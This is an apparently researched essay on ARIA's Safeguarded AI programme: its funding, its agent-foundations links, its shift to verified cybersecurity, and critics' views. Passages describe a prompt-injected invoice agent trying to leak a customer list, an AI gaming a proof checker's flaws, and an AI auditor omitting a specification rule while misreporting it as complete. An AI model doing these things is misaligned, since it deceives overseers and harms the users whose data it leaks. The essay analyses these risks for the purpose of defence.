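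This work calls for applied category theory, so Dalrymple hired people who use it. Six of the 22 projects have "category" or "categorical" in their titles, and several others use the field's tools, such as string diagrams, which show processes as boxes joined by wires. David Jaz Myers leads one of the six at the British arm of the Topos Institute, a research institute for applied category theory. The first thesis had already named his theory of systems as a model for ARIA's language, and participants at the April 2024 boundaries workshop also used the theory.

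Some of the theorists' problems concerned credal sets. Suppose a program contains two steps, a fair coin toss and a person's unpredictable choice of heads or tails. If the toss comes first, the person may see the result, so the chance that the two match could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the choice comes first, the chance is exactly 50%. Swapping two steps that look unrelated therefore changes the answer. This is a nuisance in a large model written by many people, and participants at the December 2023 workshop asked whether a different structure could avoid it.

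The first thesis is unusually clear evidence of where the mathematics came from. Dalrymple offered three versions of the structure he wanted for representing uncertainty. One came from a paper on infra-Bayesian physicalism by Kosoy and Appel, and another from computer scientists studying programs. He noted that the two groups had independently found nearly the same structure, and that Kosoy and Appel's motive had been "entirely" AI safety. As in 2022, he did not adopt physicalism itself.

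### The people

Dalrymple's career connects the two traditions, since he often visited MIRI before he began funding verification researchers. Nora Ammann joined him at ARIA as a technical specialist and later wrote the programme's current thesis. She had co-founded and led PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence. The nonprofit brings researchers who study intelligent behaviour in brains, markets and ecosystems into AI safety, on the theory that these systems can teach us about AI. Its interests overlap with those of agent foundations, but it did not begin as a formal verification project.

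Yoshua Bengio became the programme's scientific director in August 2024. The revised thesis moved towards systems he favoured, in which neural networks estimate probabilities, although Dalrymple attributed the revision to feedback from experts in general. ARIA also funded a project at Oxford on GFlowNets, a method from Bengio's laboratory for training networks to produce many good answers, each with a probability proportional to its quality.

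Bengio and the theorists came to the programme from established academic fields, and few of the theorists had worked on AI risk before. The clearest exception was Vanessa Kosoy, who had one of the 22 projects. The programme page lists her project under ALTER, an Israeli nonprofit, but the work also had an American base. According to the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, Kosoy directed the research and the project employed Alexander Appel and Gergely Szucs. David Manheim, who had written with Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, managed it. ARIA was thus paying for further work by Kosoy and Appel, the founders of infra-Bayesianism.

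### Where the money went

Each quarter, ARIA publishes its awards above £25,000. Its *Procurement Pipeline* (2024) lists £345,117 for Ashgro, an American organisation that handles money for research groups without their own legal structure. This was almost certainly Kosoy's award, because ALTER had reported that Ashgro sponsored the learning-theoretic research.

ARIA also runs a fund for "opportunity seeds", which are grants of up to £500,000 for work related to mathematics for safe AI but outside the main programme. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 of them, and four went to agent-foundations researchers or people close to them:

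- Kosoy, now at a new group called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), continued her learning-theoretic research. Kosoy, in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, says that the theory should eventually make it possible to prove that methods of aligning AI work, under clearly stated assumptions.
- Dovetail Research, where Alfred Harwood leads the funded project, studies the mathematics of agents.
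- Timaeus, represented by Daniel Murfet, uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study what neural networks learn and how. It is closer to the study of real networks than to MIRI's idealised agents.
- Martin Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Nathaniel Virgo study how to combine the "physical stance" with the "intentional stance". The philosopher Daniel Dennett used these terms for two ways of explaining a system. A thermostat is a strip of metal that bends as it warms, but one can also describe it as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. Critch's work on boundaries had raised a related question, about when a physical system counts as making decisions.

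ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists three seed awards to Ashgro. The other 12 seed awards match other recipients, so by elimination these three went to CORAL, Dovetail and Timaeus. Because ARIA lists them only under Ashgro's name, it is unclear who received which sum.

| Project | Source of the money | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's first project | Safeguarded AI | £345,117 |
| CORAL, Dovetail and Timaeus | Seeds | £1,158,741 in total (£417,729, £397,258 and £343,754) |
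| Biehl, Baltieri and Virgo | Seeds | £280,239 |
| All five | | £1,784,097 |

To see how large a share this is, one can add up every award for the programme and the seeds from July 2024 to September 2025, including those in the lists for late 2024, early 2025 and spring 2025. The total is about £34.1 million, so these five projects received about 5%. (The first list excludes value added tax and the others include it, which makes a small difference. One Oxford award appears twice in the first list. The total counts it once, because the University of Oxford reported only one award of about that size.)

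| Recipients | Awards | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-foundations researchers and people close to them | £1.8 million | 5% |
| The Topos Institute and its British arm | £3.4 million | 10% |
| Obsidian Systems, Ink & Switch and HASH, for one large contract each in July 2025 | £10.2 million | 30% |
| Everyone else | £18.7 million | 55% |

The 5% figure depends on who is included. Adding Fernando Rosas's project at the University of Sussex, which uses ideas from physics to find the simplest model that predicts a system's behaviour, would raise it to about 6%. It would be about 15% with Topos, but Topos's mathematics has its own history, and its researchers would be doing category theory even if MIRI had never existed.

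Four-fifths of the money for agent foundations came from the seed fund, which ARIA used to explore ideas outside its plan. Kosoy's first award was about 1% of the money within the plan. The largest contracts went to software companies, and most of the rest went to university research, possible applications and the study of how people should govern such systems. The AI & Democracy Foundation, for example, received £849,988.

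These sums exclude the largest planned award, £18 million that ARIA had set aside for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine learning. The organisation would have worked in secret under strict security, because Dalrymple expected that success would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. ARIA later cancelled this part of the programme.

By August 2026 the programme page listed Kosoy's first project as closed and Myers's as active. Kosoy's award was for 12 months, so the closure does not necessarily reflect a judgement on her research. Topos had also started with 12-month awards, but in September 2025 it received a further £2.6 million for 27 months.

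### Donors in common

Private donors had supported Kosoy's research before ARIA did. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* lists grants to ALTER of $423,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants. The Lightspeed grant was reserved for learning-theoretic AI research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was the main source of money for both funders. He had also donated to MIRI since it was called the Singularity Institute. In late 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations to MIRI's fundraiser.

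Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Max Tegmark. In 2015 the institute helped pay for Fallenstein and Kumar's work, years before Tegmark co-wrote the two papers on provable safety.

Open Philanthropy is a weaker link. It had been a major donor to MIRI, and ALTER (2025) acknowledges a grant from it, but for work on AI policy, not for Kosoy's mathematics. ALTER also earned unrestricted money from contracts with ARIA and the research organisation RAND. MIRI was a more direct link, because it and ARIA both helped fund Kosoy's 2025 paper on robust decisions.

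Donors who cared about AI risk thus kept this line of research going until a government agency took an interest, but they were less willing to help it grow. When Kosoy asked for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher for CORAL, the appeal raised nothing.

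## November 2025 to December 2026: the programme turns to verified software

ARIA never made its largest planned award, the £18 million for machine learning. It first paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals. ARIA then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. Close to that date, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One of these colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer, suggested stopping at once, and the chief executive agreed.

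Dalrymple gave his reasons on 28 November in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, supported this view. The award would have paid a dedicated team to give AI the skills a gatekeeper needs. He now expected ordinary models to acquire many of those skills soon without ARIA's help, so the £18 million went to the programme's tools instead.

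That was a reasonable bet on the skills, but the team also had to show that an AI with proven limits on its risk could outperform AIs without them, and better general models alone do not show that.

Early in 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as electricity grids. Teams from the first round could finish their work, and ARIA considered extending a few of their projects. Some time before May, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. ARIA said Ammann had already been running the programme alongside him. Ammann's new thesis came out in May, and on 20 May ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of work on cybersecurity.

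### Protecting the world from AI

ARIA gave a different reason for dropping the grid projects. It said rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use technology can do serious harm as well as good. The grid projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering powerful AI to customers than a general-purpose chatbot. But a gatekeeper on a grid controller does little to reduce the danger if anyone can use a dangerous model through a chat window.

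Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Dalrymple's original argument depended on that agreement, because a demonstration was supposed to persuade rivals to restrict their most powerful systems. Proofs can still make the world harder to attack without such an agreement. The programme therefore now aims at "societal resilience", and most of its intended proofs concern ordinary software that an AI might attack or help to write.

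Cybersecurity suits this purpose because software needs a much smaller world model than a town or a human body does. An attacker on a network can only send bits to a program and hope it does something its designers did not intend. In the call for proposals, ARIA argues that if a program is proven to do only what its specification allows, the attacker has nothing left to find. Attackers now have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close them all, but ARIA thinks this advantage comes from how people build software and is not inevitable.

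The argument covers only what the call terms "pure cyber", which excludes staff who give away their passwords, badly configured systems, tampering in the supply chain and signals that leak from the hardware. By the call's estimates, pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect software would not prevent most of that cost. The total runs to trillions of pounds a year, so preventing 30% would still be worthwhile.

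ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" to build and verify software and one "red team" to attack it. It has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million, more than a third of the programme's budget. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA kept the competition open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*, lists 30 November 2026 as the notification date for the next batch.

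### A locked room for an AI agent

One example in the call is a runtime, the software in which an AI agent operates, designed to contain the agent. It would control access to every file, tool and network address through tokens that the agent cannot forge.

Suppose a company's agent processes invoices. It has one token to read the invoice folder and another to message the accounts department. A criminal submits an invoice with hidden instructions to send the customer list to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow them. The runtime blocks the attempt because the agent has no token to read the list or to message that address.

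Under the specification, an agent can use only what it holds tokens for. It may pass a token to another agent, or pass on a weaker version, such as permission to read one invoice instead of the whole folder, but it can never make a stronger one. To prove this, a team would show that every operation of the runtime preserves these rules. The proof about the lift worked the same way, by showing that every move from a safe state led to another safe state.

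The proof does not depend on the agent behaving well, and the team has to assume that an attacker may have taken it over. Such an attacker could still have the agent send the accounts department a false total, because the agent has permission to send messages there. The proof limits the damage to what the agent's permissions allow, so people have to choose those permissions well.

Each team works in eight-week cycles. It builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and in the last week the team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. The red team can watch the whole process before it attacks. It looks for what a proof may have missed: a gap in the specification, a route the team did not consider, or an assumption that fails in use. With the invoice agent, it might put a shortcut to the customer list in the invoice folder. If the specification did not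 cover shortcuts, the runtime could satisfy it and still leak the list.

The call's other examples also draw a line around what the proof covers.

| Example | What a team would prove | What the proof would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Manager for a private network | Only devices that the access policy allows can find and reach each resource | Whether each device's identity is genuine |
| Server for remote logins (SSH) | No message can corrupt its memory or open a session without a valid login | The encryption routines and the operating system |
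| Filter for an AI's outputs | Every output passes through all the required checks, in order | Whether the checks recognise harmful outputs |
| Proof checker | It accepts only proofs that are valid in its logic | The software that finds the proofs |

The output filter comes closest to ARIA's original gatekeeper, but its proof has to establish much less. The gatekeeper would have let an AI act only if there was a proven limit on the harm it might do. The filter guarantees that a test examined every output, however good or bad the test is. A team could plausibly build the filter in a few months, since it needs no theory of harm.

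### The helicopter and the cost of proof

The main precedent for ARIA's new plan is HACMS, a programme at DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its researchers put formally verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and red teams attacked them. The verified parts, including the seL4 kernel, withstood the attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

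HACMS is good evidence that verified software can resist skilled attackers, and it tested this on working machines, where faults outside the proofs could have shown up. It did not make such software easy to produce. The seL4 proof took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people, who at seL4's rate would verify about 80 to 160 lines in a six-week stint, far too few for a login server. ARIA's plan therefore depends on AI greatly reducing the labour that proofs require.

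When ARIA issued the call, the published evidence for this was encouraging but mixed. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, general-purpose language models wrote a program and a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification. The success rate was 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours

Four months later, AI had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the hardest formal proofs anyone had attempted. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took experts months to check. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a project to write a version that a computer could check, which he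 expected to take years.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (4 September 2026) describes how the company's model Claude, working largely on its own, finished the formalization in 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents repeating the work. *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the repeat took 30 hours, with one agent in charge of the other 999.

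The repeat was almost nine times faster, but the first attempt had used only dozens of agents, so the total amount of work may not have fallen. Even so, the two results settle whether a machine can guide its own search for proofs. In Yudkowsky's 2006 account of chip design, a human had to choose each intermediate result because the automatic provers of the time got lost without one, but Claude chose thousands of them itself. Lean's small kernel checks every step, so nobody needs to read the 13 million lines or trust the model that wrote them.

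AI can also verify working software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs are about the compiled code that a computer runs, which matters because a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can introduce faults.

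In hindsight, Dalrymple's decision to stop the £18 million award looks good, because general models did learn to find proofs without a specialised team. But Fermat's theorem can be specified in one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. It also needs no world model, because it concerns only whole numbers. A grid operator who wants a comparable result still has to describe the grid, including how wear and weather affect it, and define what counts as harm. Even a machine that could prove anything provable would not remove this work, because it would prove useless statements as readily as useful ones.

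Ammann thinks it may be impractical to find an ordinary step-by-step proof that a neural network controlling a grid keeps it stable. The programme therefore still relies on training networks to produce certificates for such controllers, like the one for the village battery. Skill at writing Lean helps with the mathematics around these certificates, but a good enough certificate may not exist, or a computer may be unable to check it across every state of a large grid.

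A stronger search is also more likely to find flaws in the checker. If developers reward an AI whenever the checker accepts its proof, the AI will learn to exploit any flaw that lets a false proof through, and the fault in Lean's kernel in July 2026 showed that such flaws exist. This is why ARIA's example targets include a verified proof checker. The call cites Candle, a verified checker for HOL Light's logic, as a precedent. Candle was co-authored by Ramana Kumar, who had worked with MIRI's Benja Fallenstein on self-trust in HOL4. Nobody has yet built a verified checker for Lean's richer logic that is fast enough for everyday use.

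### Who should be allowed to do what

*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's public case for the cybersecurity projects, asks whether AI and formal methods are ready for an effort on the scale of the Y2K repairs. In *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that they could complete such an effort.

Saxe's first reason is that no specification states perfectly what people want. Some bugs are wrong in any program, but recognising others requires knowing what the software is for and who should be allowed to do what. If a hospital's database shows every patient's record to every doctor, whether that is a fault depends on the hospital's rules. Saxe's other reason is that modern programs depend on other organisations' programs, whose code is not shared. A proof about the whole system would have to make assumptions about the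 hidden parts, and those assumptions could be dangerously simple.

ARIA's choice of targets partly addresses the second point. A login server or network gateway stands between an organisation and everyone else, so a team can assume the worst about any incoming message without needing to know what program sent it. The first point is harder to address. The private network in ARIA's example would enforce its access policy exactly, including any mistakes in the policy. AI can help people find such mistakes, but a proof checker cannot distinguish a mistaken rule from an unusual one.

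### What remained of the theory

The second thesis keeps more of the original mathematics than readers might expect from the cybersecurity projects. Ammann still wants a common language, based on category theory, for models from different sciences. The language has to handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where an engineer can give a single probability, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. The credal sets in Dalrymple's 2022 plan are one way to combine the two.

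The language also has to cover systems with infinitely many states. Ammann requires only that a system's states form a "σ-compact" space, which means roughly that a sequence of bounded pieces can make up the whole space. The number line qualifies because the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on together include every number. Almost any quantity an engineer measures would therefore fit, whereas the exhaustive search that verified the lift works only for a finite number of states.

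Ammann's main example of a safety specification, a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, also comes from the first thesis. Such a limit is of little use in the cybersecurity projects, because a login server should never admit an unauthorised user, whatever would have happened otherwise. It would matter again if the programme returned to grids or medical devices, which Ammann hopes to reach once the tools improve.

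In climate science, epidemiology and economics, experts often disagree about what causes what, so Ammann suggests that a checker might test whether a model is consistent rather than whether it is correct. A consistent model of an epidemic would not count the same patient as both infected and immune, for example. But it could still be wrong about the world, and a safety guarantee based on it would be no better than the model. The new thesis no longer depends on the assumption in Dalrymple's 2022 plan that people could build an accurate model of everything relevant to preventing a catastrophe.

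The tools are now more ambitious. Ammann compares them to the relational model, proposed by Edgar Codd in 1970, which became the basis of most modern databases. ARIA's database would store models, specifications and proofs, and could reject any new claim that lacked a valid proof. Thousands of AI agents could work on their own copies and merge the results. If two agents made incompatible changes, the database would identify the requirement that the changes together violated, whereas today's programming tools show only which lines of text differ.

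Work on the theory also continued. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least 11 of the 22 theory projects, including Mirco Giacobbe's on supermartingales, were still active in September 2026, and at least seven had closed. In April, two of the researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, had published a paper on building Lyapunov functions for large systems from the Lyapunov functions of their parts. The thesis cites the paper in a reading list of 17 works, which also includes the papers on seL4, HACMS and guaranteed safe AI but nothing by MIRI or Vanessa Kosoy.

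### If the models stop cooperating

ARIA plans to release the tools freely, and Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would use them to train their models, so that each generation of models would make better use of the tools. He argued that a proof checker is a good way to grade a model's programs because a proof has to cover every case, while a program can pass a set of tests by luck or trickery. Under the earlier £18 million plan, one organisation would have worked in secret.

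A checker protects people from a false proof, whatever the AI's motives. But the new plan gives AI a larger role in the rest of the work. Agents would draft models and specifications, look for hidden assumptions and direct a small human team's attention to the most important decisions. An AI could weaken the invoice agent's runtime without faking a proof, by leaving the rule about shortcuts out of the specification and telling its human auditors that the specification was complete.

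Ammann assumes in the thesis that AI can speed up the work without "blind" trust, but acknowledges that how much it can contribute depends on how aligned and reliable it is. The thesis lists as an open question whether ARIA should assume that frontier models will "remain reasonably steerable through 2030". Dalrymple's reasons for the November 2025 change of course were about what models could do, and he did not say in that interview whether they had become more trustworthy.

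The 2022 plan had been more cautious about this, calling for the AI that searched for policies to be kept in a sealed computer in case it was hostile. Thousands of agents that write code, share a database and advise their own auditors would be much harder to isolate. If they stopped cooperating, the finished proofs would remain valid, but people would have to find another way to write and audit the next specification.

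## 2023 to 2026: how agent-foundations researchers judged the programmes

Nate Soares doubted that the mathematics behind Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture would work, but he respected the plan. He thought Dalrymple was unusual in having both technical hopes and a plan that might be feasible if they came true. Kolly and Segerie ended their April 2023 explanation of the architecture with this verdict.

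Soares mainly questioned whether Dalrymple would succeed, whereas Daniel Dewey, assessing MIRI in 2017, had mainly questioned how much even a mature theory of highly reliable agents would help.

### A car heading for a cliff

Yudkowsky and Soares answer no to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't want humanity to wait for a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good, and they think such a proof is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about the world the proof describes.

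Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. A circuit diagram may imply that no program can change memory cell 2 without writing to it. But if a program changes the neighbouring cells 1 and 3 fast enough, the electromagnetic disturbance can change cell 2.

They also argue that disaster is the default outcome, not a small leftover risk that a proof might remove, because people know so little about making a superintelligence friendly. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff, not one with faulty seatbelts, and they conclude that the right response is to stop.

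Dalrymple could accept the point about rowhammer, since he also says that a proof holds only relative to a model. The disagreement is over whether people can make the model good enough. The answer also shows how much MIRI's position has changed since 2013, when its slogan was that an AI without a proof definitely would not work.

Vanessa Kosoy stayed closer to the older programme. She told Petillo that people need a mathematical theory of agents in practically any future, because without one they can't say precisely what an aligned AI is. With a definition, researchers could prove that certain algorithms are safe, or at least state a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do. She doubted that experiments could replace the theory. She said developers who extrapolate from today's AIs look one step ahead and may miss a cliff three steps away.

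Like Dalrymple, Kosoy wants AIs that are not only safe but capable enough to defend people against dangerous ones. Dalrymple's checker tests a policy against a model that people have approved, whatever kind of agent found the policy. Kosoy instead uses mathematics to study the agents themselves. Her agents learn their own models of the world, and she wants to know when such an agent has the right goals. Her theory could apply in situations that nobody has modelled, but it is still incomplete.

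Other agent-foundations researchers commented on parts of the plan. John Wentworth had objected to the shutdown timer in December 2022, Abram Demski criticised the use of Markov blankets, and Scott Garrabrant helped develop the idea of boundaries. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) wrote *Shell games* about alignment proposals in general. These remarks are not verdicts on the programme, because a researcher can reject a component and still like the whole, or the reverse.

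### The *Super Mario* that nobody built

Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap began with small projects, including "infra-Bayesian *Super Mario*", a toy that was supposed to lead to models of electricity grids. A reader who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what the phrase could mean and asked Kosoy, who couldn't guess either. The reader became very sceptical of the plan because the only part they knew anything about seemed to be nonsense.

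Dalrymple's wording suggests a modest interpretation. By "infra-Bayesian" he mostly meant credal sets, so the toy example could be a game whose rules give ranges of probabilities. In such a game, Mario could reach the castle by jumping over three narrow gaps, with a 1–3% chance of falling into each, or over one wide gap, with a 0–10% chance of falling in.

| Route | Chance of success at the middle of the range | Guaranteed chance of success |
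|---|---|---|
| Three narrow gaps | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| One wide gap | 95% | 90% |

A planner that uses the midpoint of each range chooses the wide gap, while one that plans for the worst case chooses the narrow gaps. This game would need none of Kosoy and Appel's additions to the older theory, such as their update rule, which may be why neither she nor her student recognised the name.

Another reader guessed that the phrase meant running ARIA's whole gatekeeper procedure inside a video game. In a later funding call, ARIA asked for self-contained prototypes of this kind, in increasingly advanced environments such as Atari games.

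About two years after the plan appeared, one of the two people who had explained it reviewed its progress. He found that Dalrymple had done much better than expected at raising money and building coalitions, and had nearly reached the roadmap's third stage with Yoshua Bengio's support. The technical projects that were supposed to come first had fallen behind.

| Early project in the roadmap | Progress, according to the review |
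|---|---|
| A common mathematical framework for world models | In progress, with a large team of mathematicians at ARIA |
| A language model that guides a model checker | Not done |
| *Super Mario*, then electricity grids | Not done |
| Language models that write in PRISM, a language for models with probabilities | Almost there, thanks to general progress in AI |

The explainer argued that if the toy game was simple, somebody should have built it by then, and if it wasn't simple, people ought to know that. The lack of prototypes was the main reason the explainer's author did not recommend "safe by design" research more strongly to policymakers.

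A more sceptical reviewer had the same complaint about the technical work so far, which seemed to consist mostly of paying logicians and category theorists to improve the foundations. This reviewer expected small prototypes to fail, so wanted somebody to build them early. A friendlier commenter liked one narrow technical part of the plan because researchers could test it, and thought it might be useful even if the rest failed.

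ARIA's cybersecurity projects address some of this criticism, because each team has to build something that a red team then attacks. But they test proofs about software, so they will reveal little about models that mix known probabilities with unknown ones, which the toy game seems to have been meant to explore.

### What the model leaves out

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI*, a list of research projects from the summer of 2024, led to a long discussion in which Omohundro also brought up rowhammer. He thought a full solution would probably need a model of the memory chip's materials and electromagnetic fields. Engineers might then identify every dangerous pattern of memory use and translate programs into versions that avoid them. This is a good answer to a known effect, but it doesn't protect against the next one until somebody discovers it and adds it to the model.

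One reader of Kolly and Segerie's explanation asked for a guarantee that a screen would always show which program a computer is running, which sounds much easier than preventing a catastrophe. An AI might falsify the display through a "zero-day", a security flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The reader asked whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered flaw and, if the hardware and software needed proofs instead, whether the whole project could really cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

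Another reader replied that nobody has to list the flaws, because during training the checker could reject any action for which the model can't rule out an exploit. The AI would then learn to prefer simple actions that are easy to verify. The reader who wanted the screen agreed that showing that one action is safe is easier than showing that a whole system has no flaws, but doubted that such a method would become competitive soon.

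ARIA's turn to cybersecurity addresses part of this objection, because verified software gives an AI fewer flaws to exploit, and AI has made the proofs much easier to produce since 2023. But the same reader regarded computers as the easy case, and couldn't see how anyone would start to prove that an AI's words won't persuade people in ways they would have rejected beforehand.

Chemistry is also harder to model than software. Kolly and Segerie wrote that "we only need to model quantum chemistry and higher levels", and a commenter with years of experience in quantum chemistry objected to the word "only". Chemists can't reliably predict from quantum simulations whether a material will be a superconductor. Simulating how atomic nuclei move in a cube one nanometre across may take hundreds of processor cores days, and a speck a tenth of a millimetre across contains 10<sup>15</sup> such cubes.

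Nobody proposes to simulate the speck cube by cube, and the best reply available is Nora Ammann's later argument for rough but reliable limits, such as a maximum temperature. But the chemist worried about an AI inventing something whose behaviour depends on a small effect that the usual approximations miss, and whoever sets the limit has to know about that effect. Another commenter suggested a specialised AI for chemistry, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Its predictions could be good, but a safety proof would also need a limit on their error.

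The chemist did not consider the objection fatal, because people could keep AIs away from experiments, ask them for recipes with a description of the likely effects, and test the recipes under strict containment. This would reduce the danger of accidents, but it relies on the AI to describe the effects honestly, whereas Dalrymple designed his plan to work with an AI that might not be honest.

ARIA justifies funding mathematics for safe AI partly by its belief that people will eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social basis of human flourishing. The reviewer who wanted early prototypes found it very implausible that a good enough simulation would be as easy to build as the Large Hadron Collider. Dickson, writing from outside agent foundations, adds that engineers have understood the practical limits of verification for decades. ARIA's programme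 has since moved to grids and then to software, so its results will not settle this dispute.

A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues pointed out that the plan doesn't require people to write the model by hand. That would help, but people would still have to audit the model. A commenter on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a post about ARIA's first thesis, warned that if the approach relies on a theory of causality that ten people in the world know, people may discover a mistake too late. Kosoy had put the number of people who know infra-Bayesianism at three.

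Kolly and Segerie replied that good software can hide the mathematics. They cited AlgebraicJulia, which tries to make category theory usable for non-mathematicians. ARIA later made this kind of usability a goal of its tools. Such software would let an epidemiologist check the epidemiology in a model, but the few people who understand the underlying theory would still have to check the tools.

### What counts as picking a lock

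Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects includes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic from outside agent foundations, thought this project captured the dispute over the whole approach. He offered to bet against it at odds of up to ten to one, with a deadline of the end of 2026, and a co-author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI accepted. The bet required at least three copies of the lock to exist. Later in the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, the co-author put the chance of winning below 10%, because no suitable project had started in the previous six months.

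They also had to decide what "pick" means, and whether it includes taking the key from its owner's pocket. Another reader asked about a device that looks like a key but has adjustable cuts and pressure sensors. Omohundro answered that a security claim always refers to a stated class of attackers. He also suggested resisting such a device with a lock whose key-reading part reveals nothing about the correct pattern. A lock is difficult to specify, but the task is manageable because people largely agree on what a lock is for.

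Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, devised updateless decision theory, an approach to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem that helped lead Kosoy to infra-Bayesianism. In August 2024 Dai told Omohundro that philosophers do not understand human values and agency well enough for anyone to formalise what a good social system would be, and that they would probably not make enough progress in time. Cryptographers had needed decades to define concepts that seemed much simpler. MIRI had drawn a similar warning from cryptography in 2013.

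Omohundro replied that people could start with rules they already understand, such as those of a voting system or a prediction market, and prove that machines carry them out correctly. He expected AI-driven attacks on voting, banking and communications within a few years, and thought defences without formal rules would probably fail.

Dai welcomed the smaller goal as more feasible, but pointed out that a correct voting system does not stop an AI from creating a bioweapon, so the approach could not be an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro said the modest goals were only for the first stage, because people can't rely on binding agreements until they have hardware that nobody can break. He would have liked a pause too, but didn't think one would last.

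ARIA's 2026 programme is open to the same criticism. A team can specify a login server because the specification leaves out almost everything people care about. ARIA can reasonably answer that secure software gives a hostile AI fewer ways to do damage, but this benefit is much smaller than that of a safe superintelligence.

Joe Collman, who works on AI safety, questioned whether even a long specification would cover enough, though he thought the research plausibly useful and wanted to see more of it. In an exchange collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, Dalrymple suggested that until somebody solves the full problem of human values, very capable AIs should affect people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. He thought they could contribute to enormous economic growth, but not as general-purpose chatbots. Collman replied that a malicious superintelligence could still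 manipulate people indirectly, for example by leaving out information, and that he expected more from something called "guaranteed safe".

Dalrymple wanted to penalise an AI for enforcing facts about the world that its task did not require. Collman objected that people want many things to remain true that no specification mentions. If the specification did not say that rivers should keep flowing, for instance, the penalty might discourage an AI from keeping them flowing. Dalrymple's best protection against such gaps is still the time limit, which lets people revise the specification, provided that the damage is reversible.

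Kolly and Segerie were more concerned about who would write the specification. The parties to the bargain could be countries, religions, companies or generations, including future ones, and someone would have to decide how much weight each gets and how to measure its gains. Dalrymple answered that a fair way of sharing the benefits would make rivals more willing to build AI together. He admitted that the plan also needed a rule for who gets bargaining power, and suggested citizens' assemblies or elected representatives. ARIA's move to narrow applications reduces this problem, since far fewer people have a stake in how a server checks passwords.

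### A robot factory

The reviewer who expected prototypes to fail also doubted that Dalrymple's approach could produce a provably safe robot factory, which the reviewer considered about the least AIs would have to manage to be useful. If a superintelligence designed the factory, the proof would have to cover unfamiliar machines and the robots they make. The reviewer had similar questions about robots that do household chores and software that AIs write for people to run.

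Dalrymple thought his approach was most likely to fail through paralysis, in which the AI does nothing. But he thought people could probably specify some valuable and ambitious tasks without causing it. His example was robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures, and that talk to people only from a highly structured script. He conceded that such tasks might not be enough to end the acute risk period, so in this reply he was defending a useful technology rather than the original plan.

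Even with a perfect model and specification, the proof may be too hard to find. In the discussion of Goldhaber and Omohundro's list, a supporter of provable safety suggested calculating ranges guaranteed to contain a system's true outputs. A critic objected that such ranges become uncontrollably wide even for tiny networks with toy tasks, and would be worthless for a large language model. The supporter agreed that this can happen and gave the example of a checker that has to put limits on *x* − *x*, given only that *x* is between 0 and 1. The simplest method treats the two *x*'s as unrelated numbers and gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of *x* in half and checking each half separately narrows the result to −0.5 to 0.5, and using 100 pieces narrows it to −0.01 to 0.01. But for a system with 100 separate inputs, even cutting each range in half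 produces about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations to check.

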